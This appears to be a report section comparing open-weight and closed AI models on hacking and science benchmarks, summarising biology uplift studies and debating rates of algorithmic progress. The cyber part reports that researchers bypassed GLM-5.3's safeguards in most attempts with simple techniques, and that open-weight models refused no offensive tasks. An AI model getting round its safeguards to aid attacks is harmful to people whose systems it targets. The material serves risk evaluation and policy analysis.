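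Most of the information about recent models comes from the other two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones it reaches on the way to full control. CTF-Archive contains 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, which security students use for practice. The table shows the results alongside those from two science tests in the same assessment.

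| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected defenders, scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. The gap in scores is wide even though the lag is only four months, because closed frontier models improved sharply in April.

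Hacking was a weak point of open-weight models until late 2025, but by June 2026 the best of them was relatively good at it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, where its overall score matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that when CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025, the gaps were widest in software and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved 20 to 80% more, while scores on science questions were close. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics.

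A separate group of researchers estimated time horizons for hacking, the way METR does for software work. They combined seven existing benchmarks with 291 new tasks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate how long each task takes a person. The best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2, trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months, according to 4o4-ai's copy of *Import AI*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

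### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Kimi K3's hacking scores were much less impressive than its general ones. UK AISI and CAISI published the results of a joint test within a week of the model's release in July 2026, before its weights were available. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The table combines figures from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the more exact percentages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

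| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws exploited to the highest level, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes give no lag in months, but their scores imply a minimum. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 41% for GPT-5.5, a closed model twelve weeks older. K3 therefore trailed closed models by more than twelve weeks at building exploits, even though RedMonk placed it level with GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index. A harsher set-up in the joint test probably doesn't explain the gap, because GLM-5.2 scored three points higher there than in CAISI's own assessment. The institutes' overall cyber estimate for K3 has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench.

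K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path for the attacker, so the result doesn't apply to a well-defended company. But the average number of steps may understate the danger to a weakly defended company, because an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work.

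The Decoder suggests that K3 is weak at hacking because of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive hacking, so Fable's answers would contain little of it, and a model trained on them would do better on general tests than on exploits. K3's scores fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into security tasks, so they are weak evidence of distillation.

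### GLM-5.3 and its developer's own scores

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Z.ai's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 came behind those two but ahead of every other model tested. Z.ai trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the safeguards.

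Independent testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking but clearly behind the frontier. CAISI estimated the lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security research firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The two sets of attacks were not identical, so the ratio between the results means little, but the choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

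Irregular also tested how well GLM-5.3 finds known flaws in open-source software. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The tests did not forbid this, but a model that has memorized a program may also have memorized its flaws, which would make a correct answer poor evidence that it could find an unreported one. CyberGym also uses known flaws. Closed models may benefit from memory in the same way, so the finding is a reason to trust results on new problems more than results on old ones, whichever model is tested.

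The most direct comparison with the closed models of April 2026 comes from Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, described in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. On the ExploitBench flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Those rates are too close to separate the models, but they count only complete exploits, so the two could still differ on the earlier milestones. On an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded fully on 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

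AISI had left open whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 did so on complete exploits in about four months. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and restricts its own strongest hacking models, so it has an interest in presenting unrestricted ones as dangerous. But the result also means that a rival had caught up with a model Anthropic had held back from the public, and CAISI separately estimated the same four-month gap.

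In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for flaws in six releases of the Firefox browser before users had received the fixes. This is better evidence of practical ability than a benchmark score, but measuring the model's lag would require a comparison with a closed model.

### Why the cyber estimates differ

Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 further behind than CAISI does. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and combined them using a modified version of the ECI method. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 16 October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on this index and matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

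| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | models of Jan–Sept 2025 | not given | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber time horizons (4o4-ai) | GLM-5 | not given | 5.7 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
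| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, four benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, ExploitBench | Kimi K3 | below GPT-5.5 | more than 2.8 months (arithmetic) |
| CAISI (The Straits Times) | GLM-5.3 | not given | about 4 months |
| Anthropic, complete exploits (Kumari) | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | about 4 months (arithmetic) |
| Lee and Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | not given | 6 to 7 months |

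The three figures for GLM-5.3 may be closer than they look, because Lee and Barry's article appeared two months after Z.ai's announcement. If their figure measures the lag as of October, the lag at release was four to five months, and GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of March or April. If it measures the lag as of August, GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview, and the index conflicts with Anthropic's count. That conflict would not be surprising, because the index averages fifteen benchmarks, including tasks on which GLM-5.3 may be weak, while Anthropic counted a single outcome on a single benchmark.

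Epoch AI's estimated lags of six to seven months for hacking and four months for general ability do not show that open-weight models are further behind in hacking, because the general figure is an average from early 2026 that counts near misses as catching up. On estimated ECI scores alone, GLM-5.2's general lag at release was 6.9 months, about the same as the later cyber figure for GLM-5.3. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a shorter lag in hacking than overall. The evidence so far does not support a general rule that hacking abilities spread more slowly than others, although they seem to have done so in 2025.

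Most attackers cannot use the closed models at the strength that the institutes measured, because the public versions have safeguards that limit them. CAISI tested the closed models with the outer layer of those safeguards switched off, and so did the joint evaluation of Kimi K3. Open-weight models offered little resistance by comparison. K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive work, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against the protected Claude models. For someone without approved access to a closed model, an open-weight model that trails by four months may already be the most useful one available.

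### What the institutes have measured in biology and chemistry

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. One reason for caution is that a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, which lets a developer have a model practise hacking repeatedly without human help. Laboratory work offers no such quick check, so closing a gap in practical biology would probably take longer. Open-weight models may be close behind in factual knowledge of biology and chemistry, which comes largely from general training on scientific text. Developers can remove some dangerous material from the training data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes early evidence that this prevents a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but adds that nobody yet knows how precise or effective this is in practice.

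The same report gives AISI's main biology and chemistry results for models released up to October 2025. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. It also tested whether models could advise on experiments that had gone wrong, with and without photographs, and whether they could write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a piece of laboratory work. AISI scored the protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. It then tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scoring.

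| Test | First model to pass the mark | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | early 2024 | up to 60% above the experts' score |
| Advice on failed experiments | mid-2024 | almost 90% above the experts' score |
| Written protocols (feasible or not) | late 2024 | consistently detailed and accurate |
| Advice on failed experiments, with photographs | mid-2025 | above the experts' score |

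The percentages are relative to the human scores. Humans scored 38% on the biology questions, so a score 60% higher is about 61%, and even the best models missed more than a third of the available marks.

These results track the best model at each date, so they don't show how far open-weight models lag. The report estimates the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but it bases this on outside data about general ability, not on tests of biology or chemistry. The four-month figure comes from the Intelligence Index, and the eight-month figure, which AISI calls an upper bound, comes from METR's time horizons.

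The most recent milestone, advice based on photographs, is from mid-2025. If open-weight models trailed in biology by ten months, the longest of the 2026 estimates on general benchmarks, they would have passed that milestone by about May 2026. AISI cautions against this kind of extrapolation, and a measurement could prove it wrong. But it would be a worse mistake to assume that open-weight models lack these abilities because nobody has measured their lag.

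CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 comes closer to a direct comparison, at least on scientific knowledge. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 8.5 points, compared with 36 on ExploitBench. It trailed Opus 4.8 by five points, which could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about three. GLM-5.2 was therefore near the frontier on written science problems. But olympiad problems have short answers and cover three sciences at once, and they are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone do dangerous work.

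CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but only to test its safeguards. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore evidence of how willing the model is to answer such questions, and doesn't establish that it has matched any closed model in biology.

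Neither institute's report gives a lag in months for biology or chemistry. AISI could measure one by running its private question sets on successive open-weight models and finding the closed model that each one matched, as it did for hacking.

### Test scores and laboratory results

A measured lag on such questions would not show when open-weight models could help someone make a weapon, because answering questions is only part of the work. A person would also have to obtain materials, carry out delicate procedures by hand and notice when they had failed. AISI found a similar gap on a smaller scale in its tests of DNA design, where models became good at retrieving the pieces they needed but struggled to complete a design from beginning to end.

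AI help clearly improves what novices can write down. In AISI's study of protocols for recovering viruses, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also reports that novices in its internal laboratory studies could succeed at hard tasks with a language model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Heavier use may not have caused that success, because determined people probably both ask more questions and do better work.

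Hong and colleagues tested the practical step in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either mid-2025 language models or the internet alone. The main outcome was completing the whole series of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it did, a difference that is not statistically significant. A large advantage in writing a protocol can therefore coexist with no detectable advantage in carrying one out, although the two studies used different people and tasks.

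The trial does not rule out that AI helps with laboratory work. The two groups were about equal in size, so the percentages amount to roughly four successes in one and five in the other. With so few successes, a trial of this size might well miss even a doubling of a novice's chances. The whole series was also so hard that almost everyone failed, so the main outcome could not capture smaller improvements along the way. Finally, the trial tested only novices. A trained biologist who needs advice on one difficult step might gain more, or might gain nothing because the hands-on work was never the obstacle.

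By 2026, closed developers had released much stronger models than those Hong and colleagues tested, and the trial does not show what a novice could do with them. Its results are more current for open-weight models, which reached the level of the mid-2025 closed frontier on the ECI between January and April 2026. If ability in biology has kept roughly in step with general ability, the models in the trial were about as capable as the open-weight models that anyone could download in the first half of 2026.

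## How fast the training compute for a fixed ability falls

According to published estimates, the training compute needed to reach a fixed ability falls by a factor of about 2 to 60 each year. After two years, a developer would need a ninth of the original compute if the yearly factor were 3, and 1/3,600 if it were 60. A factor of roughly 10 fits the evidence best, but the data are too poor to rule out 3, and the highest estimates depend on a few unusual results.

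If the training compute for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *f* each year, it halves every 12 ln 2 / ln *f* months. The table converts some common values of *f* and applies them to a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

| Yearly factor | Halving time | Time to fall tenfold | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 25 months | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²³ |
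| 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

Most researchers call this fall "algorithmic progress", but better algorithms are only part of it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also includes better data and training techniques, because they also let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations.

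### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Researchers can measure it from models' release dates, scores and estimated training compute. Frontier progress is the extra ability that better methods give a leader at the same training compute. Measuring it requires knowing how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Developers don't train giant models with outdated methods, so researchers estimate this by extrapolating from smaller models.

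Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match. Epoch AI points out that training on those outputs lowers the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't help a leader reach new ones.

Estimates of different quantities can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and questions their apparent agreement. The first is based on data up to 2023 for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third is based on the prices of using open models.

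### Fits to scaling laws, 2012 to 2023

Early measurements used image recognition. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less training compute by 2019, a factor of 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu later showed that this method can give rates about ten times apart depending on whether the performance target is easy or hard.

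Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single target by fitting one formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the model's error at predicting the next word, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let the effective values of *N* and *D* grow with the year of publication, so that a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really had. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective size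 and effective data.

With this method, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). This was long the standard estimate and is the source of the common "3× a year" figure. But it covers only pre-training up to 2023, so it leaves out the reasoning training that produced o1 and R1.

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, now calls this assumption clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that it biases the result and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The data were too weak to show whether better methods help large models more than small ones. Versions of the formula that allowed for such a difference predicted unseen results almost as well as the one Ho and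 colleagues chose.

### The Rosetta Stone method

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures ability from test scores instead of errors in predicting text. It assigns each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The ECI uses the same method on a different scale. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year.

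They then related ability to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

In this equation, *k* is how much ability a model gains from more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. Estimating *k* requires models that differ in compute but share a recipe. The researchers had enough data for three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. They measured the slope of ability against ln *F* within each family and averaged the three slopes to get *k* = 0.168. Ten times more compute therefore adds about 0.39 to a model's ability.

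A model's *b* is its ability *C* minus *k* ln *F*, where *F* is its training compute and *k* is 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, a developer can reach the same *C* with ln *F* lower by Δ*b*/*k*. The training compute needed for a fixed ability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The weak point is *k*, as the results for the separate families show.

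| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

A low *k* raises the result in two ways. First, if extra compute adds little ability, growth in compute explains less of the observed progress and better recipes must explain more, so Δ*b* rises. Second, the formula divides this larger Δ*b* by a smaller *k* before taking the exponential. Lowering *k* from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the yearly factor from 4 to 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but could not explain it, and kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. The estimate of 6× a year is based on twelve models from one company, and the full range across the families is 1× to 50×.

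Other reasonable choices gave different estimates from the same data. Tracking the models with the best recipes at each date, instead of the most able models, raised the factor to 9×. This version is closer to catch-up progress, because a model that matches an older one with little compute has a high *b*. Estimating *k* from every model with a known training compute lowered the factor for the best recipes to 3.5×. That figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the slope includes some of the recipes' contribution. A regression that estimated both effects together gave 20×, but it has the same difficulty separating them.

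Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar arithmetic to METR's time horizons. They estimated how strongly the horizon responds to compute within two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They then calculated how fast compute would have had to grow to explain the whole rise in horizons, and attributed the shortfall in actual compute growth to better methods. This gave 3.5× a year for better methods, with an interval of about 2× to 37×. The figure is close to the 2024 estimate, even though time horizons also reflect gains from post-training. But the agreement is weak support for either figure, because the interval is very wide and the response to compute was estimated from only two model families.

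### Tracking the cheapest model at each level

The most direct way to measure catch-up is to choose a level of ability and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For every fifth point on the index, he took the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time.

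| Index level | Models on the line | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sept 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan – Sept 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan – Sept 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb – Sept 2025 | 30,000× |
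| 50 | 2 | Aug – Sept 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug – Sept 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug – Sept 2025 | 6× |

The median of these factors is 16×. Scher also calculated a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, weighting levels by how much he trusted them and excluding the top three. This came to 57×, which he rounded to 60×. After considering other studies, he estimated 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

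The 60× figure depends heavily on level 45. Leaving out that level lowers the weighted average from 57× to 25×. Leaving out level 25 as well lowers it to 17×, about the same as the median. The median also varied, from 13× when Scher used only the most reliable compute estimates to 70× when he used all of them.

Level 20 is probably the best single line. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass levels 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models that Scher could not include had probably passed at least some of the lower levels earlier, with less compute, so starting those lines at GPT-4 makes the fall look too steep. Level 20 should be the least affected because it is the closest to GPT-4's score. It also has the most models and covers more than two years, while the lines from level 30 upwards cover nine months or less. Its factor of 9× is the lowest of the nine factors to which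 Scher gave any weight.

### A comparison of two Qwen models

Scher checked the trend against two open-weight models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher added 10% for post-training to get 8.6 × 10²⁴. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or one eleventh as much. In its reasoning mode, the newer model beat the older one.

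An elevenfold fall in 7.5 months equals a factor of 47 a year. This shows that such rates occur, but it doesn't show that they are typical, because Scher picked two models that were both unusually efficient when they came out. The comparison is also between a reasoning model and one that answers directly. That difference doesn't explain the whole result, because the two base models, before post-training, also scored about the same on a separate set of tests.

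A comparison over a longer period gives a much lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimate implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

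### The dispute over 16× and 60×

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, challenged Scher's results. He suspected that they depended mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a level of ability, the next developer to reach it can use much less compute without having invented anything. Shah suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with such models and with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

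Scher had already refitted each line leaving out one record-setting model at a time. He then repeated the whole analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong, but thought the average had fallen a lot for such a small change in the data. He preferred the median, which is less sensitive to outliers.

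The problem that Shah described still affects level 45. Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less compute, but developers had not become much more efficient in that week. Without Grok 3, the compute needed for that level still falls about 3,000-fold a year, so other models must also contribute to the steep slope. The Rosetta Stone paper gives a similar example, in which GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

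Shah thought such results showed that the method is unreliable. Scher agreed that they make any exact number doubtful, but argued that most levels still point to a rate well above the old 3×. Most levels do give more than 3×, but errors in the data can push many of them up together. The method keeps only record lows, so if Epoch AI has greatly underestimated a model's compute, that model sets a false record, while an overestimate usually has no effect. A few such underestimates led an early version of Scher's analysis to give about 200× a year.

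Another problem is that developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly used less compute, but Scher left it out because there was no good estimate of its compute. Including it would have made the line less steep. Shah thought missing closed models would usually bias the estimates the other way.

Shah also objected that newer models' scores gain more from benchmark-focused training and leaked test questions. Scher accepted these as important limitations. By the end, they disagreed less. Shah thought 3× was too low for catch-up progress, and that 16× to 26× was reasonable, or slightly high, for the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score.

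Both also forecast the least compute that any model would have needed to reach 65 on the Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. The comparison was with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released exactly a year before that date. It took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9.

| Forecaster | Central forecast | Implied yearly factor | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 20× | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
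| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 13× | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ |

Current scores can't settle the matter because the index has changed, and a score of 65 no longer represents the same ability. In June 2026, the best closed model scored 60 on the version then in use, less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored on the 2025 version. Someone would have to run the 2025 version on the small models of 2026 and estimate how much compute each one took. Even that probably wouldn't show who was right, because Shah's interval lies entirely within Scher's. It would be a better test of the old estimate, because if the requirement had fallen only threefold, to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be outside Shah's interval, although still inside Scher's.

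### Compute that the estimates leave out

Most published figures for training compute cover only pre-training. This mattered little when post-training used little compute. Scher believes post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he used. But some developers now use a lot of compute for post-training, as with Grok 4. If a new model used as much compute in post-training as in pre-training, the published figure would be half the true one, and an apparent tenfold fall would actually be fivefold. Epoch AI's review found too little public data to correct for this.

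The usual figures also leave out compute that a developer spent on another model. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, only the small model's own training counts. That is the right figure for a follower who can use the large model, because someone else has already paid to train it, so Scher included such models. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main Rosetta Stone estimate because they wanted to know how ability depends on a model's own training. Including them changed the factor only slightly, from about 6× to 5×. But developers often don't disclose how they made their data, so neither Scher nor Ho and colleagues could reliably tell which models were trained this way.

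Reasoning models raise a different problem because they use more of their compute after training. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, while Qwen2.5-72B generated about 8.5 million. At Scher's preferred prices, the newer Qwen3 model cost eleven times as much to run on the test, although training it took a tenth of the compute. Shah argued that training compute is no longer a good measure of the resources an ability requires when developers can shift them from training to use.

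Scher replied that for dangerous abilities, the cost of use rarely matters compared with whether the model can do the task at all. He cited a study in which language models built working exploits for about $24 each, which almost any attacker could afford. Shah thought this would hold for a task that was both catastrophic and cheap, but that current models were far from that point. He also thought running costs matter for the most demanding useful work. The running cost therefore matters to an attacker who wants to run thousands of long attacks, but not to one who needs a single exploit.

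The arrival of reasoning models may also have temporarily raised the measured rates. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as ten times more training compute would have given them. One tenfold gain within two years multiplies the yearly factor by the square root of ten, or about 3.2, so steady progress of 5× a year would look like 16×. This could explain part of the fall at levels 5 to 20, where the lines begin with GPT-4. It is a weaker explanation for levels 35 and 40, because those lines begin on the day of the release of R1, which already had reasoning training.

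### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to trace the gains to particular inventions. The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components saved less than half the compute. The components and the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers together made training 7.9 times more efficient. Even with published estimates for improvements the team didn't test, the total efficiency gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

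The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the gap between them widened with scale. To reach a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times more compute than the transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times more. The team extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated these savings:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
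|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| All other improvements in the estimate | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The total gain equals 2.1× a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period was only about 20×, or 1.3× a year. This would mean that most of the measured progress came from using two inventions at ever larger scale rather than from a steady supply of new ones.

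A follower who reaches an old ability with less compute is moving to a smaller scale, where better methods save less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains an extreme version of this idea, in which ability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. In arbitrary units, an ability of 1,000,000 takes 100,000 units of compute when *A* is 10, 10,000 when *A* is 100, and 1,000 when *A* is 1,000. Raising *A* further saves nothing, because the developer is using too little compute to benefit. A leader with 100,000 units keeps gaining until *A* reaches 100,000. Real methods are unlikely to stop helping so abruptly, but the example shows how catch-up could slow for an old ability while the frontier keeps advancing.

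The evidence for this effect is only suggestive. Epoch AI objects that the team trained its LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude, and small changes in the slopes make a large difference. In the version that Epoch AI reviewed, the extrapolation gave more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in each direction, and the two large inventions still accounted for most of the gain. But the study stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

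*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding but suggests another reason for it. Researchers may have focused on developing methods that suit large scales because their compute was growing. In that case, developers with less compute might find methods that work well at small scale if they looked for them.

### Choosing a rate

Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess was that the training compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of 10 a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He called the evidence shoddy and said he might change his estimate from day to day.

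| Source | Basis of the estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | experiments with small models, extrapolated | 2.1× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | errors in predicting text | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
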